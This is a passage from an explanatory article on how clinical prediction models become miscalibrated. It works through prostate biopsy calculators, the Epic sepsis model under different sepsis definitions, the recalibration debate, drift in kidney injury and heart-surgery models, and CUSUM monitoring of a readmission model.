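| White man of 65, PSA of 5, no other risk factor | 7.2% high-grade, 19.3% low-grade | 22.9% high-grade, 21.2% low-grade |
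| African American man of 55, otherwise the same | 12.1% high-grade, 17.6% low-grade | 20.4% high-grade, 32.8% low-grade |

The gain in ranking was small, but the difference in calibration would change which men are offered a biopsy. With a threshold of 10%, a urologist would offer the 65-year-old a biopsy if using the PBCG model but not if using the PCPT calculator. At every threshold that matters in practice, using the PCPT calculator led to worse decisions than biopsying every man.

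The PBCG model beat that policy only from a threshold of about 10%, and there only narrowly. Ankerst and colleagues put the advantage at 27 fewer biopsies per 1,000 men in North America and 24 in Europe, with no high-grade cancer missed. (The nine-to-one ratio that goes with a 10% threshold turns their net-benefit figures, 0.0027 and 0.0024, into about 24 and 22.)

Recalibration could not have turned the old calculator into the new one; the individual coefficients had to change. An intercept shift large enough to raise the 65-year-old's predicted risk from 7.2% to 22.9% would also raise the 55-year-old's from 12.1% to 35%, well above the PBCG model's 20.4%. Adjusting the slope as well would not help, because recalibration keeps the ranking of patients and the two calculators rank these men in opposite orders.

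### More cores, higher grades, fewer men

Urologists in the trial took six cores per biopsy, while the median in the PBCG data was 12 in North America and 10 in Europe. Taking more cores makes a biopsy more likely to hit a small tumour, and earlier studies, including some within the trial, confirm that it finds more cancer. The calculator predicts whether a biopsy will find cancer rather than whether the man has it, so the same man's risk in that sense is higher with twelve cores than with six.

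An earlier negative biopsy is also stronger evidence against cancer when more cores were taken. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 men have cancer, and six cores detect 60% of the cancers while twelve detect 80%. Of the 820 men with a negative six-core biopsy, 120 (15%) have cancer. Of the 760 with a negative twelve-core biopsy, 60 (8%) do. Accordingly, the PBCG model lowers a man's estimated risk more for a previous negative biopsy than the PCPT calculator does.

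Pathologists also changed how they grade cancers, and now give a high-grade score to some that the 1990s scheme classed as low-grade. Regrading does not change the total number of cancers. For the 65-year-old, the risk of any cancer is 26.5% by the PCPT calculator and 44.1% by the PBCG model, so regrading alone cannot explain the gap between the models.

Urologists have also become more selective about whom to biopsy. They often repeat the PSA test and look for a harmless cause first. This removes many low-risk men before biopsy, so those who remain are more likely to have cancer at the same PSA. The same kind of selection may have affected ADNEX. Ankerst and colleagues suggest the cores, the grading and the selection as explanations, but they did not test how much each contributed.

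Even within the trial, the relationship between PSA and risk depended on why a man had a biopsy. In *The prostate cancer prevention trial risk calculator*, Vickers, Sjoberg and colleagues separated the biopsies that doctors ordered because of a suspicious result from those that the protocol required at the end. Risk rose less steeply with PSA in the men with a suspicious result. The calculator of the time greatly overestimated risk above the usual PSA thresholds, giving 44% at a PSA of 5 when the real figure was 26%, and Vickers and colleagues suggested revising it. The later version that Ankerst and colleagues tested gives the 65-year-old a risk close to 26%, which was too low for the PBCG hospitals.

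### Family history in a trial and in a clinic

The trial's protocol required an answer about family history from every participant. In a clinic, a doctor may record a relative's prostate cancer only if the relative died of it or had it young. Ankerst and colleagues think this is why family history has a larger coefficient in the PBCG model.

An invented example shows how the same men can produce two different coefficients:

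| Family history | Men | High-grade cancers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| A relative with a mild cancer | 160 | 24 | 15% |
| A relative with a deadly cancer | 40 | 12 | 30% |

In the trial, 200 men answer yes when asked about family history, and 36 of them (18%) have high-grade cancer, compared with 10% of those who answer no. The odds ratio is 1.98, so the logistic regression coefficient is ln 1.98, or 0.68. In the clinic, the notes mention family history for only 40 men, of whom 30% have high-grade cancer. The other 160, who have a mildly affected relative, are now in the "no" group, raising its risk to 104/960, or 10.8%. The odds ratio rises to 3.53 and the coefficient to 1.26.

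Each coefficient is correct for the way its own data were collected. The trial's model, applied to the clinic's notes, gives an 18% risk to men whose risk is 30% and predicts 103 cancers when there are 116. The clinic's model, applied to the trial's forms, gives a 30% risk to every man with an affected relative, including the 160 whose risk is 15%, and predicts 147 cancers. A new intercept would correct either total, but the predictions for men with a family history would still be wrong. Correcting those requires a new coefficient, or asking the trial's question about family history at the clinic.

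Swaminathan and colleagues list family history among the possible reasons why the PCPT calculator's predictions were too low. In the example, though, the difference in recording produces an O:E ratio of only 1.12, and the 65-year-old, whose predicted risk more than tripled with the new model, had no family history. The recording of family history explains one coefficient better than it explains the overall underestimation. Clinic records were also incomplete, with family history missing for 15% of the North American biopsies, including all of those from one hospital, and for 43% of the European ones.

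The rectal examination has a larger coefficient in the PBCG model too. Academic urologists who specialise in prostate cancer did a larger share of the examinations than in the trial, and an abnormal finding may predict cancer more strongly when a specialist makes it.

The new model is not well calibrated everywhere either. *A comparative effectiveness analysis of the PBCG vs. PCPT risks calculators* in a multi-ethnic cohort found the PBCG model better calibrated for white men, whose risk the PCPT calculator underestimated. For Black men and men of other groups, the PCPT calculator seemed better calibrated, because the PBCG model's predictions were too high at most levels of risk. The two calculators ranked men about equally well, with AUROCs for high-risk cancer of 0.64 and 0.65.

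*Accommodating heterogeneous missing data patterns for prostate cancer risk prediction* reports another test, on 5,540 biopsies, in which the PBCG model's average prediction was off by 5.9 percentage points. Adding prostate size as a predictor raised the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.756, but the average prediction was then off by 10.1 points.

### A sepsis model and two definitions of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. No single test identifies it, and doctors can often be sure only afterwards. Anyone who builds a model to predict it therefore needs a rule in a computer program that decides from hospital records which patients had sepsis and when it began. The recorded outcome depends on that rule, just as the outcome in the prostate calculators depended on how many needle samples the urologist took.

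Epic Systems, whose software most American hospitals use, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital billing and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Billing differs between hospitals and departments, and this definition leaves out any sepsis that doctors missed.

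Andrew Wong and others at the university tested the model in 2021. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 38,455 hospital stays and that both discrimination and calibration were poor.

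The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed two thirds of the cases. These figures imply that about 7% of all the patients had sepsis, so an alert raised a patient's estimated risk from roughly 7% to 12%.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the study because it left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model.

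A mismatch in definitions could affect both ranking and calibration. Ranking suffers because of timing. If sepsis begins when a doctor orders antibiotics, the data just before that moment already reflect the doctor's suspicion, and antibiotics were among the model's predictors. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients no better than chance when it was tested only on data from before any sepsis test or treatment.

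Calibration suffers when definitions differ, because the number of cases depends on the definition. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* applied three interpretations of one definition to the same intensive-care database and found between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis. A model whose average predicted risk was correct under the narrowest interpretation would have an O:E ratio of 2.5 under the widest.

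The mismatch is therefore a plausible cause of the miscalibration at Michigan, but nobody has shown that it was the cause. To show this, researchers would need to count sepsis cases among the same patients, with the same scores, under both Epic's definition and Michigan's. The lack of tuning, the use of antibiotics as predictors, and differences between Michigan's patients and those in Epic's data could each have caused poor calibration too. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write only that the outcome labels may have contributed.

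Other hospitals had similar results with the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reported that in two county emergency departments in 2023, the alert caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

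### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses an ensemble of decision trees and lets each hospital retrain the model on its own records. It is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires a suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) and signs of organ damage. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

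Wong and colleagues tested the new version at four health systems in 227,091 hospital visits. All four had retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. They also looked up the score that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases at each site:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Sepsis among patients reaching that score |
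|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Patients who scored at least 29 in Oregon had sepsis more often than patients who scored at least 35 in Cleveland, so even after local retraining, the same score could correspond to different risks at different hospitals. The second version changed the training outcome, the algorithm and the local tuning together, so it is unclear from its better results which fault had limited the first version's performance.

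Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the kind of comparison that the first version lacks. They took 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system, with scores from a locally trained second version that clinicians never saw, and counted sepsis in three ways:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Calibration error (ECE) | Visits with sepsis + ECE |
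|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 | 7.9% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 | 8.2% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 8.0% |

As with the gestational diabetes model, the last column is a check on the direction of the error. If a model overestimates risk in every risk group, the sum in that column equals its average prediction. The scores were the same under all three sepsis definitions, and the sum is about 8% each time, so the model overestimated risk in nearly every group. It predicted almost three times as many cases as there were under Sepsis-3, four times as many as under the CDC's definition, and almost seven times as many as under SEP-1.

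The choice of definition alone more than doubled the apparent error, but the scores were too high even under the definition the model was trained on. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, although a nurse who sees a number between 0 and 100 could easily read it that way.

The results also depend on whether hospital stays or individual predictions are counted, since the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local retraining on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. They first judged each stay by its highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5% of the patients with a score of 25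 or more had sepsis. When they instead moved through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, and sepsis followed in only 4% of cases with a score of 25 or more. A probability attached to the alert would therefore have to be almost four times as high for the whole stay as for the next eight hours.

### Recalibrate now, or find the cause first?

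Van Calster and colleagues advised in 2019 that researchers who find a model poorly calibrated should consider updating it, starting with the intercept and refitting all the coefficients if the new sample is large enough. They expect hospitals to differ in ways that no set of predictors captures, and patient populations to change over time, so a model needs continued monitoring wherever doctors use it.

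Their example is the model for blocked coronary arteries that had a slope of 0.63 in Innsbruck. It also overestimated risk there, with an intercept of −1.04, even though the disease was more common in the Innsbruck patients (44%) than in the development data (31%). Re-estimating the coefficients corrected the calibration curve but did not show why the predictions had been too high in a population with more disease.

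Swaminathan and colleagues object to what they call reflexive recalibration, adjusting a miscalibrated model without asking why it is miscalibrated. They quote the 2019 advice as an example, which is a little harsh because the wording was only "should be considered". Van Calster and colleagues wrote on behalf of an expert group that included Andrew Vickers, who is also one of the objectors.

Their main argument is a thought experiment. Researchers build Model X from patients at hospital A to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B tests it, finds it miscalibrated, and recalibrates it into Model X*. The cause is that the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently. Which model is better then depends on what other hospitals do:

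| How pathologists work | Better model |
|---|---|
| Most hospitals work like A | X in most places |
| Most hospitals work like B | X* in most places |
| Both methods are common | X or X*, depending on the hospital's method |
| Three methods are common | X, X* or a third model, depending on the method |
| Most work like A, and B is about to adopt A's method | X, even at hospital B |

The last row can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 patients at both hospitals have aggressive tumours, 30% of which return, and the other 600 have milder tumours, 10% of which return. Hospital A's pathologists class only the 400 aggressive tumours as high-grade, so Model X gives high-grade patients a risk of 30% and low-grade patients 10%. Hospital B's pathologists also class 200 of the milder tumours as high-grade. Model X then predicts 600 × 30% + 400 × 10% = 220 recurrences at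 B, but only 180 occur. Recalibration on B's data lowers the high-grade risk to 140/600, or 23%, and Model X* fits hospital B.

The next year, B adopts A's method. Its high-grade group shrinks to the 400 aggressive tumours, and 30% of them still return, but X* predicts a risk of 23% for those patients. If B's doctors use X* and offer further treatment from a predicted risk of 25%, they will offer it to none of the 400, of whom 120 will have a recurrence. The original model would have correctly predicted a 30% risk for this group.

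Swaminathan and colleagues also ask how local a correction should be. London differs more from the north-east of England than from Paris, so a model for each country would still miss differences within countries. Most hospitals could not develop their own model. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds. A unit that small might need years to collect the 100 to 200 sepsis cases that a validation requires.

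Shifting the intercept for a new ethnic group amounts to adding a coefficient for race, which many researchers reject without a strong causal reason. The shift also doesn't always fix calibration. Two dementia models still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones with a new intercept, apparently because their developers had studied younger people, in whom weight and cholesterol relate differently to dementia.

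*Improving patient prostate cancer risk assessment* (Strobl, Vickers and colleagues, 2015) compared the fixed PCPT calculator with versions updated every year at five sites in the United States, England and Austria. Simple annual recalibration greatly improved calibration at four of the five sites. In Austria, the fixed calculator was already the best and the recalibrated version was nearly as good, so unnecessary updating did little harm there.

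*External Validation of the Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group Risk Calculator* reports that a new intercept improved both the calibration and the net benefit of the PBCG model in a Swedish screening population. Hospitals often cannot find the cause of miscalibration. This was the case in Bogotá, but a corrected intercept still removed most of the error.

Annual updating would also correct for hospital B's change of method, but slowly. *The Next Generation of Clinical Decision Making Tools* (Ankerst, Strobl and colleagues, 2015) recalibrated each year on the data from all previous years. If B had ten years of records when it switched, ten elevenths of the data would still reflect the old method a year later. A hospital that knew about the switch could leave out the old records.

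Swaminathan and colleagues accept that researchers may not have the expertise and data for a full explanation, and they do not oppose recalibration itself. They argue that even a partial explanation helps, and the prostate calculators support this view. Twelve cores and the newer grading are now common practice, so the PBCG hospitals resemble a typical hospital B, and a new model for general use made more sense than a separate correction at each site. The same explanation also helps predict where the PBCG model may fail next. Its data come mainly from standard biopsies, and its developers warn that it may not be well calibrated when urologists use magnetic resonance imaging to guide the needle.

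A hospital has to choose a definition of sepsis before it can recalibrate the sepsis model. With the Mass General Brigham figures, recalibration would lower the average score from about 8% to 2.9% under Sepsis-3 or to 1.2% under SEP-1. Either version would look perfectly calibrated on average against its own definition, even though the patients and their treatment would be the same.

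## Kidney injury models over nine years: what decay looks like

A model can be miscalibrated on the day a hospital installs it if the hospital defines sepsis differently, or takes more cores per biopsy, than the hospitals where the model was developed. To show that a model became worse, researchers need an earlier measurement from the same place, made in the same way. Davis, Lasko and colleagues had nine years of such measurements for *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017).

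Acute kidney injury is a loss of kidney function over hours or days. The models predicted which patients without it on arrival would develop it during their hospital stay.

### Seven models in one hospital system

Davis and colleagues built seven models from 2003 admissions to the US Department of Veterans Affairs' national network of hospitals for military veterans. They used common regression and machine learning methods, including a random forest and a neural network, and tested each model on admissions from the next nine years.

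All seven models kept ranking patients as well as before, so anyone monitoring only the AUROC would have noticed no change in nine years. But all seven came to overestimate the risk of kidney injury, by different amounts. The overestimation grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. These two were also calibrated over a range of predicted risks that included more of the admissions.

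The word "decay" fits the regression models because their average prediction was correct at the start, in 2003. An ordinary logistic regression has an average prediction equal to the event rate in its training data. The error then grew, although the hospital system, the outcome and the method of testing stayed the same. The kidney injury models were also built for research, so their predictions can't have changed anyone's treatment. EuroSCORE II in Bogotá, by contrast, was wrong from the first year of data and showed no trend.

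These findings don't identify the cause. If doctors had tested kidney function less often over the years, fewer injuries would have been recorded, and the models would have seemed to overestimate risk even if injuries were just as common.

Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, extends the comparison to models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Every method again kept its ability to rank patients by risk but lost calibration. The random forest and the neural network again lost less calibration than most of the regressions, though a ridge regression drifted about as little as the random forest.

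### Three ways for an event rate to fall

Davis and colleagues compared the drift with changes in the patients. Changes in the rate of kidney injury were strongly linked to the growing overestimation, while changes in the relationships between predictors and outcome coincided with the points where the seven methods diverged. In the mortality models, changes in case mix also contributed.

An invented example separates these causes. A model puts 1,000 patients into a low-risk group at 4% and a high-risk group at 24%, and in the development year it is exactly right. Later the event rate falls from 8% to 6%, for one of three reasons:

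| What changed | High-risk patients | True risk, low and high group | Expected events | Observed events | O:E ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (development year) | 200 | 4% and 24% | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Fewer high-risk patients | 100 | 4% and 24% | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Everyone's risk fell by a quarter | 200 | 3% and 18% | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Only the high-risk group's risk fell | 200 | 4% and 14% | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

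The same fall in the event rate leaves calibration intact if it comes from a change in case mix, but damages it if patients' risks have fallen. Of the three changes, only a general fall in risk resembles the kidney injury results, where ranking was nearly unchanged and predictions were too high. A new intercept would largely correct those predictions. If only the high-risk group's risk had fallen, the model would need a new coefficient.

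Random forests and neural networks may have been less susceptible than the regressions to changes in case mix because they can represent interactions that a plain regression leaves out. Suppose a cruder model ignores the two groups and gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 8%. It also predicts the right number of events in the development year. When the number of high-risk patients halves, it still predicts 80 events, but only 60 occur. A model that misses some of the differences between patients becomes miscalibrated after a change that a more detailed model accounts for. The ridge regression fits this explanation less well, because a penalty adds no flexibility.

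The evidence linking drift to its causes is correlational, and any two quantities that trend over the same nine years will correlate. The link to the event rate has at least some arithmetic support, because predictions that don't fall with the rate must end up too high. The association between changing coefficients and diverging methods is harder to interpret.

Davis and colleagues conclude that hospitals should update regression and machine learning models on different schedules, and should respond to periods of rapid drift instead of waiting for a fixed annual or biannual date. Responding to drift this way requires detecting it as it happens, which is the purpose of sequential tests that raise an alarm.

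### A heart-surgery score that was already wrong

The original EuroSCORE, the older relative of the model tested in Bogotá, gives a less clean example. It exists in a simple additive form and a logistic form, which produces probabilities. According to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, its developers collected their data in eight European countries between September and December 1995 and used 13,302 patients. Hickey and others followed the logistic version through the heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland mentioned in the first section:

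| | Start (2001) | End (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| O:E ratio, as published | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Share of operations that were only a coronary bypass | 67.5% | 51.2% |

The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.

These averages allow a rough division of the error into what was present at the start and what developed during the study. At the start, mortality was 4.1% against a predicted 5.6%, a ratio of 0.73 (slightly below the published ratio). If that ratio had held, an average predicted risk of 7.6% at the end would have meant a mortality of 5.6%, but actual mortality was 2.8%. Mortality relative to the score therefore halved during the study, and the final ratio of 0.37 is the product of 0.73 and 0.50. The halving is decay in the same sense as at the veterans' hospitals. The initial gap could be decay from the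 years between 1995 and 2001, or the model may never have suited these hospitals.

A change in case mix can't explain the halving. Surgeons were operating on patients with higher scores, and the AUROC of at least 0.79 shows that those patients did die more often. The number of deaths should therefore have risen, but it fell. Hickey blames the model's failure to adjust for a declining baseline risk.

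The decline wasn't uniform, though. *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) let the coefficients change over time. The effects of urgency and of a hole in the wall between the heart's lower chambers after a heart attack stayed fairly stable, but poor function of the left ventricle and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than in the fixed model. Correcting only the intercept would have left the predicted risks for patients with poor ventricular function or aortic surgery too high relative to everyone else's.

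It can also be hard to tell whether the patients have changed. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* describes a 15-year national series in which mortality among patients in their eighties halved, to 4.4% in the last year, while their average EuroSCORE stayed high. Its possible explanations include better anaesthesia and better care around the operation, but patients of a given age may also have become fitter. That would be a change in case mix, but EuroSCORE doesn't measure fitness directly, so in the data it would look as if surgery had become safer.

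### When a change in case mix should matter

In the table of invented patients, changing only the case mix lowered the AUROC but did not affect calibration. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that this is typical of prognosis, whereas in diagnosis such a change typically affects calibration but not the AUROC.

He first notes that the AUROC depends on how the predictors are distributed given the outcome, while calibration depends on how often the outcome occurs given the predictors. He then defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, with the process that leads from causes to effects staying the same.

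In prognosis, the predictors usually cause the outcome or at least precede it. Suppose a model that predicts heart attacks and strokes over ten years from age and diabetes is moved from general practice to a diabetes clinic. A 60-year-old with diabetes has the same risk in either place, so the model stays calibrated. But it ranks patients by risk less well, because everyone at the clinic has diabetes and that predictor no longer distinguishes between them.

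In diagnosis, the predictors are usually effects of the disease, as when a stroke causes an abnormality on a brain scan. At a referral centre for suspected strokes, a higher proportion of patients have had one, but strokes look the same on scans there as anywhere else. Patients with and without strokes are therefore as easy to tell apart as before, and the AUROC doesn't change. But a patient with a given scan is now more likely to have had a stroke, so the model's probabilities are too low. Rebalancing the training data causes the opposite error, making the probabilities too high.

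Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If the share of smokers differs between two populations, a model that uses yellow fingers as a predictor can change in both calibration and discrimination.

A simulation illustrates the two main cases. It has three settings with different patients, and the model comes from the screening setting. The figures below are what a correctly fitted model would show, calculated from van Amsterdam's settings:

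| Setting | Prognosis: event rate | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Diagnosis: disease rate | AUROC | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 9% | 0.70 | 0 | 20% | 0.76 | 0 |
| General practice | 33% | 0.65 | 0 | 33% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Hospital | 33% | 0.61 | 0 | 50% | 0.76 | 1.39 |

When the diagnostic model predicts a risk of 20%, the actual risk is 33% in general practice and 50% in the hospital. The prognostic model's predicted risks are correct everywhere, even though the event rate more than triples. Its AUROC differs between general practice and the hospital despite equal event rates, because risk varies less among the hospital patients.

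He argues that if a model's calibration and discrimination are both the same in two hospitals, the hospitals weren't meaningfully different, so the model hasn't really been tested. One changing while the other stays the same would be better evidence of robustness. He also suggests that developers who need dependable probabilities should prefer predictors that cause the outcome, and that a model whose predictors include effects of the outcome probably needs recalibrating in every new place.

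If a prognostic model's error is zero for every combination of characteristics, its average error stays zero however common each combination becomes, as long as no new combinations appear. Real models don't reach this condition, called strong calibration, so the rule holds only approximately for them. It should hold more closely the better a model fits different kinds of patient.

Van Amsterdam tested the other half of the theory, on discrimination, with a public registry of cardiovascular prediction models. For each of 1,170 validations of 342 models, he calculated the relative change in the AUROC's distance from 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as −20%. The variance of this change was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (interval 3.4 to 15.1). That agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the validations, of 11 models, were diagnostic. The registry had no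 numerical data on calibration, so the theory's claim about calibration, which matters most here, remains untested.

### The two examples against the theory

Both examples in this section involve prognostic models, so a change in case mix alone should have changed the models' AUROCs but not their calibration. Instead, all seven models at the veterans' hospitals kept their discrimination but lost calibration. Either the risk for patients with given characteristics fell, or the models had errors that a new mix of patients exposed. Davis and colleagues' results give some support to both explanations. The falling event rate affected all the models, while changes in case mix affected some regressions more than the flexible models.

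The kidney injury models may also have been partly diagnostic. If some predictors were early signs of a failing kidney rather than causes of it, a drop in cases would lower the true risks and leave the ranking intact. In the invented example, removing a quarter of the events without changing how the remaining patients look gives an O:E ratio of 0.77 and an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for a general fall in risk. No one could use yearly calibration figures to tell the two apart.

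EuroSCORE's AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 as its case mix changed, as the theory predicts for a prognostic model. Mortality also halved relative to the score, but this falls outside the theory's definition of a case-mix change because the process leading from patient to outcome had changed.

ADNEX is a diagnostic model and fits better, since its main fault was that its predictions were too low overall. If the cancer rate rose from about 30% to 49% and benign and malignant tumours looked the same as before, that alone would produce a calibration intercept of about 0.8, close to the 0.81 observed. This doesn't settle why ADNEX was miscalibrated, since age, one of its predictors, is clearly not an effect of the tumour.

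### Drift over time, or a difference between sites

*Validation is not enough* examines clinical AI systems already in use in hospitals, and its findings agree with the veterans' study on the main point. Calibration intercepts and slopes drifted substantially while the AUROC remained acceptable for long periods. The suspected causes differ, however. Loss of calibration was more consistently associated with rising numbers of missing inputs, data delays and changes in which predictors were available than with changes in demographics or the event rate. A live model depends on data feeds that can fail, whereas researchers who test a model on stored records may never see a delay. These findings are also associations, so a hospital that repaired its data feeds might not restore its calibration.

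*Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), describes other studies that followed models over time. One tested four models that predict death in hospital on 1.83 million Maryland discharge records over two and a half years. It found that the models stayed useful for more than a year before gradually declining, but it measured AUROC, accuracy, precision and recall, none of which shows whether the predicted probabilities were right. Another study tested five machine learning models on data from British heart surgery from 2012 to 2019 and found strong evidence that they got worse.

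But the review also uses "calibration drift" for differences between places. In its example, a sepsis model trained at hospital A, where 10% of patients have sepsis, underestimates risk at hospital B, where 20% do. The model predicts half as many cases as hospital B has from the first day, and if neither hospital changes, it will still do so ten years later. Guan and colleagues do distinguish variation between sites from variation over time, and note that the two are mathematically equivalent, since both compare two sets of data. A calibration figure therefore can't show which one is present, though they call for different action. Hospital B should have recalibrated the model before using it, and monitoring it for change would never have revealed the problem.

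They also attribute the kidney injury drift to "label shift", which they define as a change in how common the outcome is while patients with and without the outcome each look the same as before. A falling event rate isn't enough to establish label shift, because the rate fell equally in all three versions of the invented example.

*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a study of thyroid cancer that resists radioactive iodine, discusses external calibration drift, but it compares two centres rather than two time periods. At the second centre, its random forest had an AUROC approaching 0.90, a calibration slope of 0.304 and an O:E ratio of 0.613. A slope that low means the predictions were about three times too spread out on the log-odds scale. Overfitting could cause this, in which case the model was miscalibrated before it was used at the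 second centre.

Mixing the two kinds of comparison also confuses the question of which models stay calibrated longest. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* concludes that classical regressions often hold their calibration well as data change, the reverse of what Davis and colleagues found. Some of its evidence does compare models over time. In a study of hospital readmission, logistic regression had slopes near 1 on later patients, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. Other evidence comes from external validation or from overfitting in small samples, including a random forest's slope of 1.41 that is wrongly presented as a sign of overfitting. Overfitting pushes the slope below 1.

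The readmission result and the kidney injury result may both be right, because a slope measures the spread of the predictions and Davis and colleagues' main finding was about their level. Slopes of 0.88 to 0.93 on later patients also don't show that the tree models got worse. A random forest with a slope of 0.9 in both its first and fifth years is miscalibrated but hasn't decayed.

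## A failed test on a readmission model: decayed, or never right?

Davis and colleagues measured their kidney injury models every year from the start, so they could show that the models had decayed. A hospital that has just installed a model has no such history. It can instead run a monitor, a program that compares each new patient's predicted risk with the outcome and raises an alarm when the two disagree by more than chance would explain. A model that has got worse can set off the alarm, but so will one that was already wrong when the monitor started. If that original error is small, the alarm may not come for a year, and people will tend to think the model has got worse.

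### What a monitor can check

In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) compared ways to monitor a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmission within 30 days of discharge. A doctor sees the predicted risk and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment. The researchers simulated the patients, treatment decisions and outcomes, so they knew exactly when the patients' risks changed.

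They considered three criteria, two of which use predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of high-risk patients (here, predicted risk above 50%) who return to hospital. The negative predictive value is the share of low-risk patients who do not.

| Criterion | What must hold | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Both values stay above set thresholds | The model's results when it won approval |
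| Subgroup predictive values | Both values stay above set thresholds in each of several chosen groups | Each group's results before launch, which may require extra data |
| No overconfident risk | No patient's predicted risk is more extreme than the true risk, apart from a small tolerance | The predictions themselves |

Readmission rates can change within subgroups while the overall average stays the same. Suppose 70% of the patients a model classes as high-risk return to hospital. If that share rises to 80% among the men and falls to 60% among an equal number of women, the average is still 70%, and only the subgroup criterion fails.

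The overconfidence criterion drops the two classes and looks at the probabilities:

s × (f − p) ≤ δ

Here f is the predicted risk, p is the true risk, and δ is the tolerance. The sign s is +1 if f is above 50% and −1 if it is below. The inequality has to hold at all times, for every kind of patient, with or without a follow-up appointment. Feng and colleagues therefore describe it as a check of strong calibration within a tolerance.

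Because of the sign, the criterion counts an error only if the prediction is closer to certainty than the truth is. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points:

| Predicted risk | True risk | s × (f − p) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | +0.10 | Fails |
| 80% | 90% | −0.10 | Holds |
| 10% | 15% | +0.05 | Fails |
| 10% | 5% | −0.05 | Holds |

The last row shows a serious gap for clinical use. Most predicted risks in medicine are below 50%, and the best-documented kind of decay is a falling event rate with unchanged predictions. The heart-risk equations could overestimate a patient's risk fourfold and still meet this criterion, as long as the predicted risk was below 50%.

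### A simulated change at patient 500

All three monitors use a running total called a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For the overconfidence criterion, each patient adds

s × (f − Y) − δ

where Y is 1 if the patient returns to hospital and 0 if not. A patient with a predicted risk of 80% who stays out of hospital adds 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78, and one who returns subtracts 0.22. If 80% is the true risk, the average step is −0.02 and the total drifts downwards. If the true risk is only 70%, the average step is +0.08, and the total climbs by about 8 for every 100 such patients.

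A problem could begin with any patient, so the monitor calculates the total starting from each one and keeps the highest. It does this for all patients together and for each chosen subgroup. The alarm goes off when the highest total passes a control limit. To set the limit, a computer repeatedly simulates outcomes for the same patients as if every prediction were wrong by exactly the tolerance, and records how high the total gets by chance.

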